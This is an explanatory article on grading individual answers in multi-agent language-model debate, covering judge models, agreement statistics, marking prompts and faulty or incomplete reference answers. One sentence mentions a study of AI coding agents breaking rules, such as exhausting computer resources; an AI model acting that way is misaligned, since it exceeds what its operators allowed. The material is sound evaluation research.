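# Grading Individual Answers in Multi-Agent Debate with Automated Judges and Error Taxonomies

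## Individual answers in a multi-agent debate and how grading is measured

In multi-agent debate, several large language models, the text-generating programs behind services such as ChatGPT, answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. Each model is called an agent, and the agents may be copies of one model or different models. After the last round, a rule turns their answers into a single group answer. Researchers use debate mostly to improve accuracy on mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge questions with known correct answers.

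That stored answer is the reference answer. Most studies score a debate only by comparing the group's final answer with it. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) criticise this practice in *The Confident Liar* because it ignores the exchange that debate is meant to produce. A finer method marks every individual answer, meaning the answer one agent gives in one round. When answers are free text, the marker is often another language model, called the judge, which is given the reference answer and returns a verdict such as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A person or a model can then assign each wrong answer a type from an error taxonomy, a list of error types with definitions. The judge also makes mistakes, and the standard way to measure them is to have humans mark some of the same answers.

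### How a debate runs

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the form of multi-agent debate that many later studies follow. They distinguished it from an older proposal, also called debate, in which AI agents argue and humans assess the arguments.

Each agent first answers the question without seeing the others' responses. The debate program then copies the other agents' responses, including their reasoning, into each agent's next prompt and asks for an updated answer. This exchange can repeat any number of times. Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds to limit computation. With five or more agents, they had a model summarise the responses first because the full text no longer fitted into the prompt.

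In one of their printed examples, the agents had to count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent first answered 225, and another gave the correct answer, 595 (175 + 140 + 280). After reading the correct solution, the first agent fixed its count of rubies but kept a faulty formula for the emeralds and answered 560. It reached 595 only after another exchange.

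The wording of the revision prompt varies between studies and can affect the results. Du and colleagues found that prompts encouraging agents to stick to their own solutions produced longer debates and better final answers. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) instructs agents to change their answers only for a concrete logical reason, and to flag and explain each change. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents state whether they keep or change their answer and give a confidence score from 0 to 100. Such flags are useful to a grader, though a grader can detect a change just by comparing an agent's successive answers.

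Agents in a debate don't always speak at the same time. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, surveyed 141 studies describing 151 debate designs. Agents contributed simultaneously in 47.0% of the designs and one after another in 42.4%. When agents take turns from the start, the second speaker may have read the first speaker's answer, so only the first answer is certain to be independent.

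The agents decide the group's answer collectively in 52.3% of the designs in that survey. A designated judge decides in another 39.1%, and 4.0% try for a collective answer first and use a judge if the agents tie or fail to agree. Majority vote is the most common rule, used in 46.4% of the 97 designs that specify one, followed by consensus (20.6%), where the agents continue until all agree or they reach a cap on rounds. Some debates instead end in a synthesis, where one agent reads the exchange and writes the final answer. Motger and colleagues found no accepted definition of multi-agent debate. They required at least two AI agents discussing the same task, which rules out a single model reflecting on its own work.

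### The table of answers by agent and round

In a hypothetical example, three agents debate the question "Which planet in the Solar System has the shortest day?", and two of them first answer Mercury. The reference answer is Jupiter, which rotates once in about 9.9 hours according to NASA's *Jupiter* page. The table shows the agents' first answers and three possible outcomes of a single revision.

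| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0, first answers | Mercury | Mercury | Jupiter | Mercury |
| Round 1, if C holds out | Mercury | Mercury | Jupiter | Mercury |
| Round 1, if C gives way | Mercury | Mercury | Mercury | Mercury |
| Round 1, if C persuades A | Jupiter | Mercury | Jupiter | Jupiter |

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) also numbers the first answers as round 0. Some other papers start at 1. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, three answer rounds consist of one initial answer and two revisions. Without further explanation, "two rounds of debate" can therefore mean one revision or two.

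The symbol $a_i^{(t)}$ denotes the answer that agent $i$ gives in round $t$. A grader marks each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and the individual accuracy for a round is the average mark over all agents and questions. Wynn and colleagues drew 100 questions from each of three datasets and had three agents give a first answer and two revisions, which makes 900 individual answers for every 100 group answers. They computed their headline accuracy from the group answers, but needed the individual answers to trace how agents moved between correct and incorrect answers.

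An agent's response usually contains reasoning as well as an answer, so a program must first extract the answer, and sometimes it can't. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) scores these unreadable answers as wrong and reports that they are most common in round 0. Debate would then appear to improve on the first vote merely because more of the later answers were readable. To avoid this, the paper's comparison uses only questions on which every agent gave a readable answer at both the start and the end.

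In the Jupiter table, the group scores zero whether agent C keeps its correct answer or switches to the wrong one, but individual accuracy is one third if C keeps it and zero if C switches. When C persuades A, the group scores full marks although B is still wrong.

Real debates show the same loss of information. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), five agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and disagreed on 1,040 of them. The agents then either reconsidered the disputed questions alone or read one another's full reasoning. Majority-vote accuracy over all 4,900 questions was 77.35% in both conditions, because debate gave the group 107 newly correct answers and 107 newly wrong ones compared with reflection. Individual accuracy on the disputed questions was 42.17% after solitary reflection and 45.87% after debate. This 3.7-point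 difference amounts to less than one point when spread over all 4,900 questions, but none of it appears in the group score.

Individual answers also show when a group had the right answer and failed to use it. *When Debate Helps* (2026) uses the term "headroom" for cases where at least one agent has the correct answer but the majority vote misses it. Round 0 of the Jupiter debate is one such case. In one of the designs tested in the paper, at least one agent started with the right answer on 84.93% of questions on average, but the final answers were only 1.64 percentage points more accurate than the first vote.

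Voting corrects errors only to the extent that voters err independently, and *Who Convinced Whom?* estimates the dependence between agents from each agent's marks in each round. In the usual formula, $n$ voters whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$ are equivalent to $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent voters, so three agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.5. A debate can lower this effective number of voters without changing accuracy, and the final answers alone would not reveal the drop.

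### The judge inside a debate and the judge outside it

The word "judge" has two uses in this literature, the first of which is for a participant in the debate. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), two debaters defend assigned, opposite positions on whether a model's response contains an error, and a judge that sees their arguments but not their private reasoning decides the final answer. *Minority Sentinel* includes a comparison method in which OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the whole transcript and picks an answer based on the quality of the reasoning rather than the number of votes. This kind of judge has no reference answer. Like the agents, it has to work out the right answer, and its choice becomes the group's answer.

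The judge that grades individual answers is outside the debate. It grades the answers after they are written, usually with access to the reference answer, and the agents never see its verdicts. Its mistakes are measurement errors that make the debate system look better or worse than it is, whereas mistakes by a judge inside the debate are failures of the system, and a fair score should count them. From here on, "judge" means the outside one.

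Keramati and colleagues separate the two functions. Two agents argue, a third called the Synthesizer writes the final answer, and a separate model scores the arguments for justification, use of evidence and adherence to instructions. Scoring this reasoning is a different task from grading answers, since an agent can reach a correct answer by flawed reasoning.

Du and colleagues already used an outside judge with reference material in 2023. They had agents write short biographies of 524 computer scientists and compared the results with facts taken from Wikipedia. ChatGPT judged whether each biography was consistent with each fact, answering yes, no or uncertain. The scoring excluded facts judged "uncertain" and, as Du and colleagues acknowledged, could not catch false statements about things the reference facts did not mention. Their arithmetic and multiple-choice questions did not need such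 a judge, because a number or letter can be compared directly with the reference answer.

### Several routes to one wrong answer

Marking "Mercury" as incorrect doesn't explain why the agent gave that answer. The agent may not have known how fast the planets rotate, which would be a knowledge gap, an error attributed to a missing fact or concept. It may have taken "day" to mean "year", and Mercury does have the shortest year, at 88 Earth days. That would be a misreading, in which the agent answers a different question from the one asked. Or it may have reasoned that planets closer to the Sun move faster, which would be an overgeneralisation, a rule applied beyond the cases where it holds. The rule is true of orbits, and NASA gives Mercury the highest orbital speed of any planet, but it is not true of rotation. Mercury takes 59 Earth days to turn once and 176 to complete a full cycle of day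 and night, so its day is longer than Jupiter's on either meaning of the word.

Debate can cause errors between agents that a single model working alone can't make. If agent C first answers Jupiter and then switches to Mercury to agree with the others, the error is labeled an interaction failure. Such a case is visible only in the table of answers by round, because in the last round C's "Mercury" looks the same as everyone else's.

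### Comparing the judge with a human grader

Researchers test a judge by having people mark a sample of the answers it has marked, then counting how often each combination of marks occurs. With two possible marks, there are four combinations. Here is an invented sample of 100 answers.

| | Human: correct | Human: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Judge: wrong | 5 | 5 | 10 |
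| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge marked five wrong answers correct (false acceptances) and five correct answers wrong (false rejections). This table has no category for verdicts such as "not attempted", so someone has to decide where to count them, and that decision can change the results.

All of this assumes that the human mark is correct. Medical researchers have long used the same table to evaluate diagnostic tests. According to *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, they increasingly write "reference standard" instead of "gold standard" because the standard may itself be wrong. If a tired human grader accepts the wrong answer "Mercury", a judge that correctly rejects it will look too strict.

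Two rates describe the judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it accepts, here 85 of 90, or 94.4%. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here 5 of 10, or 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) defines the rates this way and estimates them from a calibration set, a set of answers marked by both humans and the judge. In grading, the "positive" case is the correct answer, whereas in medicine it is normally the disease. A study that treated errors as the positive case would swap the names of the two rates.

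Specificity is especially important for studying errors, because the judge passes only the answers it marks wrong to the error taxonomy. In the sample, it marks ten answers wrong, but five of them are correct, so half of the error labels would describe mistakes that never happened. The judge also misses five real mistakes, which would receive no label.

The share of a judge's rejections that are wrong depends on the questions as well as on the judge. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes that sensitivity and specificity are generally considered stable for a given test, whereas the reliability of a single positive or negative result varies with how common the condition is. If the same judge grades a harder set in which half of the answers are wrong, about 90% of its rejections will be justified. This assumes that the judge does no worse on harder questions, which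 may be optimistic.

A sample of 100 answers also gives an imprecise estimate of specificity in this example. Only ten of the answers are wrong, so the 95% confidence interval for the 50% specificity runs from roughly 24% to 76%. The interval for sensitivity, based on the 90 correct answers, runs from about 88% to 98%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that researchers publish both rates with their intervals.

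Many studies give a single figure instead. The simplest is raw agreement, the share of answers on which judge and human give the same mark, which here is (85 + 5)/100, or 90%. That sounds good, but a judge that accepted every answer without reading it would also agree with the human 90% of the time. Cohen (1960), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, proposed a measure that corrects for this, now known as Cohen's kappa:

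$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if two graders mark independently, each at their usual rates. In the sample, judge and human each mark 90% of answers correct. By chance, both would say "correct" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of answers and "wrong" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so $p_e$ is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and values below 0 are possible. For comparison, Motger and colleagues reached an average kappa of 0.70 with one another when choosing papers for their survey.

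Raw agreement of 90% is compatible with very different judges and samples. Each row below describes 100 invented answers.

| Sample | Both correct | Both wrong | False acceptances | False rejections | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the answers correct | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 90% | 0.80 |
| The example above | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 94.4% | 50% | 0.44 |
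| Judge accepts everything | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.00 |
| No shared "wrong" marks | 90 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 94.7% | 0% | −0.05 |

Kappa is useful for detecting a judge that accepts every answer, but when one mark is rare, chance agreement comes close to 1 and a handful of disagreements can pull kappa down to zero or below. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of rule-breaking by AI coding agents, the judge Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on violations involving reading files, but −0.02 on violations involving exhausting a computer's resources, which were very sparse. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), ratings of legal summaries on one scale matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. A low kappa on a set of mostly correct answers may therefore mean that the judge is poor or merely that there are too few wrong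 answers to test it on. Sensitivity and specificity, with the counts behind them, help distinguish these cases.

Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, where a judge picks the better of two responses without a reference answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 0.849 with human experts and a kappa of 0.511. Every other judge had a gap of at least 35 percentage points. Chance probably explains less of this gap than the figures suggest. With two labels used equally often, a raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of about 0.70. But Norman and colleagues excluded comparisons that humans had called a tie when they calculated raw agreement, and seem to have included them for kappa, so the two figures cover different sets of comparisons. They attribute the large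 gap to MT-Bench's balanced labels, but for a given number of labels, balance lowers chance agreement, which would narrow the gap.

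## How a judge marks an answer against a reference answer

An agreement figure applies to a judge model and its marking prompt together. If the reference answer is "December 20" and an agent answers "December", the same model can mark the answer wrong under one prompt and correct under another. The prompt also determines which answers go on to the error taxonomy, so it matters as much as the choice of judge model.

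### One marking call

Each marking call grades one agent's answer from one round. A program first extracts that answer from the agent's response. This is harder in a debate because a revised response tends to discuss other agents' answers too. For example, "Agent A says Mercury, but Jupiter turns faster" names two planets but endorses only Jupiter. Having agents repeat their answer on a marked last line makes it easier to extract.

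The program could skip extraction and give the judge the whole response, but long text can make a judge less accurate. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested an early judge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, in April 2023 on answers from five question-answering systems. GPT-3.5 agreed with human graders on 90% of answers of up to 35 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but on only 40% of the longest answers, those of about 175 tokens or more. Length may not be the only cause, since Microsoft's Bing Chat wrote the longest answers on average and also formatted them unusually. Bing Chat often ended with a question offering to explain more, which Wang and colleagues deleted because the judge might have answered it instead of grading.

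Extraction can also remove too much. If the program cuts "Jupiter, or perhaps Saturn" down to "Jupiter", the judge never sees the second planet and will mark the answer correct.

The judge then receives the question, the reference answer, the agent's answer and some marking rules. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 hardly any rules. They asked it whether the answer was correct according to the question and the reference answers, and told it to reply yes or no. The invented prompt below has rules for several cases that theirs leaves open.

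> Decide whether the submitted answer to the question below is correct. Treat the reference answer as true even if you disagree with it.
>
> 1. Accept other names, spellings and wordings for the same thing.
> 2. Accept extra detail unless it contradicts the reference answer.
> 3. Reject an answer that is less specific than the question requires.
> 4. Ignore expressions of doubt such as "I think". But if the answer offers two or more conflicting candidates, reject it, even if one of them matches.
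> 5. If the answer offers no candidate, mark it NOT ATTEMPTED.
>
> Question: Which planet in the Solar System has the shortest day?
> Reference answer: Jupiter
> Submitted answer: Jupiter, or perhaps Saturn
>
> Explain your decision briefly. On the last line, write "Verdict:" followed by CORRECT, INCORRECT or NOT ATTEMPTED.

A judge that follows these rules should return the following verdicts.

| Submitted answer | Verdict | Reason |
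|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | Correct | Same as the reference |
| The fifth planet from the Sun | Correct | Another wording (rule 1) |
| I think it's Jupiter, at just under ten hours | Correct | Doubt and extra detail (rules 2 and 4) |
| One of the gas giants | Incorrect | Not specific enough (rule 3) |
| Jupiter, or perhaps Saturn | Incorrect | Two conflicting candidates (rule 4) |
| Mercury | Incorrect | A different planet |
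| I can't tell without the rotation periods | Not attempted | No candidate (rule 5) |

Even these easy cases require knowledge that isn't in the prompt. The reference answer is just "Jupiter", so the judge has to supply the fact that Jupiter is the fifth planet from the Sun.

Published marking rules differ on several of these points. The human annotators in *Judging the Judges* (2024) rejected underspecified answers, such as "December" for "December 20", and accepted extra information only if it was true and did not conflict with the rest of the answer. Under that rule "Jupiter, or perhaps Saturn" fails. Wang and colleagues required different levels of precision for different questions, and accepted "Canada" for where a television series was filmed. They counted misspelt answers as wrong, but rule 1 above does not.

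Grading rules differ most when an agent names the right planet but gets something else wrong, as in "Jupiter, whose day lasts twelve hours". Wang and colleagues looked only at the direct answer and ignored any explanation. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, told their annotators to mark the whole response wrong if any part of it was wrong. Nearly every answer in a debate comes with reasoning, so under the second rule a correct answer counts as an error if the argument for it is flawed. Either rule is defensible, but accuracy figures from different rules are not comparable. The invented prompt has the same effect as Wang and colleagues' rule here, because its reference answer contains nothing that contradicts the twelve hours.

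Some questions have several right answers. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, used questions such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, accepted any answer on a list of right answers. They also wrote questions that nobody could answer without further information. For those, the judge marked a request for clarification as correct and any specific answer as incorrect. An agent can therefore be right to decline to answer, and the judge's prompt has to specify when.

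### Reading the verdict

The last step is to turn the judge's text into a mark. A program looks for the verdict line and ignores the rest. Because "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", a program that only searches for "CORRECT" will count every rejection as an acceptance.

The prompt above puts the explanation before the verdict because a language model writes from left to right, so reasons written after a verdict cannot have informed it. Wang and colleagues tried both orders with GPT-3.5. On answers from GPT-4, agreement with humans was 80.9% with a bare yes or no, 64.3% with a verdict followed by a reason, and 86.0% with step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. On the very short answers of an older search-based system, though, reasoning first lowered agreement from 93.6% to 90.2%. Many newer models reason before they reply regardless of the prompt, so the effect may be smaller now.

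Some judges don't return a usable verdict. Krumdick and colleagues dropped one small model, Gemma 2 2B, as a judge because it did not reliably follow the output format. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) examined earlier graders that could reply "cannot judge". Between 79% and 89% of the answers that got this reply were correct, so leaving them out of the results would remove far more correct answers than wrong ones.

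The program should also mark each distinct answer to a question once and reuse the verdict whenever that answer recurs. Agents in a debate often give identical answers, and a judge that marked each one separately could accept "Jupiter" from agent A and reject it from agent C. Their scores would then differ even though their answers were the same.

### Two marks, three marks or a score

The simplest scale has two marks, correct and incorrect. On this scale the judge has to mark "I can't tell" as incorrect, so an agent that declines to guess gets the same mark as one that guesses wrong. A third mark, "not attempted", separates the two cases, but the researcher must then decide whether accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly or only the share of attempted ones.

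In a pilot study by Feng and colleagues, human annotators found 115 correct answers, 26 wrong ones and 37 abstentions. Accuracy is 81.6% if abstentions are excluded and 64.6% if they count as failures. For a debate, it is safest to report all three counts for each round. An agent that moves from "I can't tell" to a wrong answer, such as "Mercury", has become worse informed, but a scale with two marks would not show this because both answers score zero.

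Partial credit needs a finer scale. A common one is Answer Accuracy, a metric in RAGAS, a software library for evaluating systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, used it to test 54 judge models. The judge compares the answer with the reference twice, under two prompts that present the texts in different orders. Each time it gives 0 for no alignment, 2 for partial alignment or 4 for exact alignment. Dividing by 4 puts each score on a scale from 0 to 1, and the metric is the average of the two:

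$$\text{Answer Accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{S_1}{4} + \frac{S_2}{4}\right), \qquad S_1, S_2 \in \{0, 2, 4\}$$

The change of order is meant to offset position bias, a tendency to treat a text differently depending on its position in the prompt. Suppose the judge gives "Jupiter, or perhaps Saturn" a 2 under the first prompt and a 4 under the second. These ratings convert to 0.5 and 1, which average to 0.75.

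Only five results are possible (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), and 0.5 is ambiguous. It can come from two scores of 2, which means the judge rated the answer half right both times, or from a 0 and a 4, which means its two ratings contradicted each other. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, so a researcher who uses the metric should keep both raw scores.

Graded scores also require a pass mark, because an answer has to be counted as right or wrong before it can enter an error taxonomy. The hedged Jupiter answer, which scores 0.75, needs an error label if the pass mark is 1 but not if it is 0.5. I expect partial credit to bring little benefit in return for this extra decision when answers are short and factual, and to help most with longer answers that have several parts.

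In *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark built from German public law exams, three judge models score each essay from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 against a model solution. They give credit for departing from that solution only if the departure is legally sound. The benchmark also tests the judges by having them grade three control answers for every case: the model solution itself, the solution to a different case, and a restatement of the facts. The first should score near the top and the other two near the bottom. A debate study could do the same by submitting the reference answer ("Jupiter"), the reference answer to another question, and a paraphrase of the question. If a judge misgrades any of these, the study has found a fault in the judge without human marking.

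### Why exact string matching gave way to judges

Before automated judges came into use, programs graded answers by comparing strings. Under the traditional exact match rule, an answer is correct only if it matches a reference answer character for character. This worked tolerably for systems that produced only a name or a date. Chatbots answer in sentences, so researchers loosened the rule to containment, which accepts any answer that includes a reference answer.

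To measure how much both rules missed, Wang and colleagues marked by hand the answers of five systems to questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, and TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. The resulting dataset, EVOUNA, has since become a common test for graders. On Natural Questions, the search-based system scored 59.2% by exact match and 68.9% by human marking, while GPT-4 scored 61.8% by containment and 78.8% by human marking. The rules also placed the search-based system slightly ahead of ChatGPT-3.5, although human graders scored ChatGPT-3.5 four points higher.

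Some of the causes are trivial. "September 8, 2010" does not match "8 September 2010", and "Leonardo" does not contain "Leonardo da Vinci". Containment can also accept a wrong answer that mentions the right one, such as "Mercury, not Jupiter" when the reference answer is "Jupiter". This is rare when systems answer alone, but it is likely to be more common in debates, where agents are supposed to discuss rival answers.

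However, the first language-model judge, GPT-3.5, was not clearly better than string matching. Going by the proportions that Wang and colleagues report for all the Natural Questions answers, both methods accepted 80% of the correct answers, but string matching rejected 96% of the wrong ones and GPT-3.5 only 88%. GPT-3.5 did better than string matching on the shortest answers and much worse on Bing Chat's. Its marks placed Bing Chat last of the five systems on these questions, while human graders placed Bing Chat near the top.

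Wang and colleagues then sorted each grader's errors by hand, taking 100 for each system's answers. They used six types for GPT-3.5. The ranges below show how each type's share varied across the five systems.

| Type of judge error | Example | Share of GPT-3.5's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | "Photosynthesis" is the reference, and the judge rejects a description of "the photosynthetic process" | 16–52% |
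| Synonym | "Physician" is the reference, and the judge rejects "a medical practitioner" | 12–22% |
| Literal interpretation | "Peacock" is the reference, and the judge accepts "Many birds have beautiful tails" | 4–21% |
| Overgeneralisation | "Jane Austen" is the reference, and the judge accepts "An English author" | 6–17% |
| Misleading emphasis | "Nitrogen" is the reference, and the judge accepts "Oxygen", given with nitrogen's correct percentage | 2–7% |
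| Unknowable reasons | "Prafulla Chandra Ghosh" is the reference, and the judge accepts "Dr. Bidhan Chandra Roy" | 8–19% |

These are mistakes by the judge, so "overgeneralisation" here does not mean that an agent applied a rule too broadly. Most of the examples are illustrations, but the last row describes a real error, in which GPT-3.5 accepted the wrong name for the first chief minister of West Bengal. Wang and colleagues define literal interpretation as failing to recognise a correct answer, but their example is a wrong answer that the judge accepts. Someone applying the list to new errors could follow either the definition or the example.

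Judges have since become more accurate than containment. In 2026, Feng and colleagues used a binary judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to grade a new sample of EVOUNA answers. The judge was given only the question, the references and the answer, while the human annotators looked up the facts themselves. The judge rejected about 20% of the correct answers and accepted about 3% of the wrong ones, compared with 28% and 6% for containment. Exact match rejected 82% of the correct answers.

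String comparison is still useful when answers are numbers or option letters. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that a program checking school mathematics answers against the answer key was more precise than any other method it measured. Programs and judges also work well together. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) compared answers by fixed rules first and used a judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, only when the rules were inconclusive, which happened for 0.4% of responses. Its questions were mostly multiple choice, and a debate on free-text questions would need the judge far more often.

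### References that are wrong

A judge can follow its instructions perfectly and still give the wrong verdict if the reference answer is wrong. This is more likely with hard questions, because few people can check the answers.

Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of 2,500 very difficult questions, shows how bad the problem can get. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts review every item, with models' answers as additional evidence. They confirmed 641 items unchanged, revised 1,170, and marked 689 as uncertain because they could not determine whether those items were valid. Nearly half of the revisions would not normally affect scores, because they changed only the worked solution, which graders normally ignore. The other 624 revisions, covering a quarter of the exam, changed the question or the answer.

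One of the faulty items concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. The question asked how often the target accepts the draft's proposals when both are the same model. The original reference answer put the acceptance rate below 1, on the grounds that hardware introduces small numerical differences. In theory the rate is exactly 1, but an agent that gave this answer would have received an "incorrect" verdict and then an error label, perhaps "knowledge gap".

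After the repairs, the accuracy of seven leading models rose by about 30 to 40 percentage points on the items whose question or answer had changed. GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on those items, and from 33.4% to 43.3% on the whole exam. Some of this gain may come from the method, because disagreement between models and the answer key helped to identify suspect items, and the repairs may have moved the key towards answers that models tend to give. But human experts made the final decisions, and about 90% of the defects in the answers were plain errors rather than problems of format or wording.

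Easier material has the same problem. MT-Bench, a popular test for chatbots, includes reference answers written by GPT-4 for its mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40 and found 15 that were wrong or inconsistent. One contains an arithmetic error, gives the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3, and concludes that the triangle does not exist.

Current evidence suggests that a model asked to look for such faults would miss many of them. Saxena and colleagues studied questions about images that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one from the same family got wrong. They asked how many of these errors were real failures of the larger model and how many were due to bad annotations or ambiguous questions. GPT-5.4 attributed the error to the annotation or question in 2.6% of 1,300 cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 10.5%. Three of the study's authors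 labelled a subsample of 127 by hand and, by majority vote, did so in 15.7%.

That is only 20 items, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 23%. It also applies only to questions that a larger model had unexpectedly failed, where bad annotations should be more common than in a benchmark as a whole. Still, the individual verdicts give little reason to trust the models. Claude agreed with the human majority on 84.3% of the items, exactly what a rater would score by never finding fault with an item. GPT-5.4 agreed on 88.2%.

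Debate makes it easier to choose which reference answers to check first. If several different models independently give the same first answer and it contradicts the reference, a person should check that reference.

### References that are incomplete

More often, the reference is true but leaves out other correct answers. A question may have several, the facts may have changed since someone wrote the list, or a correct answer may be more or less detailed than the reference.

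Feng and colleagues estimated the size of this problem in EVOUNA, whose original labels record whether a human found each answer consistent with the references. When new annotators checked the facts instead, about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect were factually correct, while only about 4% of those labelled correct were wrong. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

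People made the original EVOUNA labels, so better judges would not have prevented their errors. A judge may agree perfectly with human graders because both relied on the same incomplete list of reference answers. In their development data, Feng and colleagues found 26 answers originally labeled incorrect that their own annotators judged correct. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges that also saw retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

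Feng and colleagues built their own grader, FactForm, around this difference. It first searches Wikipedia using only the question, so the agent's answer cannot influence which evidence it finds, and then writes a short factual note. The same note serves every answer to that question, which would suit a debate well because one question can produce nine answers.

The judge then fills in a fixed form, and a program turns its entries into a score. An answer that matches a reference gets 1 whatever the note contains. Otherwise, an answer gets 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it. The judge uses its own knowledge to mark a different answer only if the note is missing or doesn't address it. In that case, "correct" is worth 0.75, "unsure" 0.5 and "incorrect" 0. An answer with several candidates gets 0.25. A false statement about what the question asks cuts the score to a quarter.

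The final score also includes the judge's overall estimate $h$ of the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer:

$$s = 0.9B + 0.1h$$

Here $B$ is the score from the form. "Jupiter, or perhaps Saturn" has a $B$ of 0.25, so its final score is between 0.225 and 0.325, depending on $h$. The same answer fails under the invented prompt and would get full credit under containment.

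On the fresh EVOUNA answers, FactForm reduced the average shortfall on correct answers to 0.082, compared with 0.198 for the binary judge given only references. But it was more lenient on wrong answers, which received an average score of 0.073, compared with 0.027 from the binary judge. I think FactForm is the better choice for studying error types, because rejecting a correct answer adds a nonexistent error to the taxonomy. The stricter judge might be better when the main goal is to catch every wrong answer.

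### When the judge disagrees with the reference

The invented prompt instructs the judge to treat the reference as true even if the judge disagrees with it, but judges don't always comply. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. They wrote one candidate answer to match each original reference and another to match its replacement, then had 13 judge models grade both candidates against both references. A judge that follows the instruction would accept only the candidate that matches the reference in its prompt. In the Jupiter example, with "Mercury" as the replacement reference, it should accept "Mercury" and reject "Jupiter".

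The table shows the share of verdicts that followed the reference on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the replacement was a random answer of the same general type.

| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Most mistakes were rejections of answers that plainly matched the replaced reference, but Llama must also have accepted some of the original answers, which contradicted the reference it was given. Its 36.2% accuracy is an average over equal numbers of matching and non-matching answers, so even if it rejected every matching answer, it must have accepted at least 27.6% of the original ones.

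Lee and colleagues traced the failures to the judges' own beliefs. The drop almost disappeared when the replaced reference was the answer the judge would have given. The drop was larger when the replacement was famous, and generally larger for random replacements than for plausible ones. Larger models did not consistently follow the reference more closely, and adding detailed instructions, examples or step-by-step reasoning to the prompt did not fix the problem.

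They conclude that this is a fundamental limitation of model judges, but judging by their own figures, the problem may now be small on short factual questions when the judge is a strong reasoning model. GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, and the reasoning version of Qwen did far better than the ordinary one. A study that uses a cheap judge should not assume the problem is small.

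If the reference is faulty, a judge that disobeys its instructions and relies on its own knowledge may pass a correct answer. But the scores don't show which answers the judge compared with the reference and which it marked from memory. Marking from memory is also most likely to go wrong on recent facts, where an up-to-date reference contradicts what an older judge learned in training.

### Judging without a reference

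Without a reference answer, the judge has to work out the answer itself, which makes marking as hard as the original question. *VerifyBench* (2025) includes a prompt for marking mathematics this way. It provides a problem and a proposed solution, instructs the judge to analyse both, and requires a final line with yes or no. The format is almost the same as with a reference.

Krumdick and colleagues ran the clearest comparison. They collected 1,200 responses to questions on mathematics, reasoning, business and finance, and had three people mark each one. Each judge then graded the responses without a reference, with a reference it had written itself, and with one written or corrected by a human. The table gives each judge's agreement with the human marks, split by whether the judge could answer the question itself. The scores appear to be kappas rather than raw agreement, because they are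 so low for a yes-or-no task.

| Judge | Could the judge answer? | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
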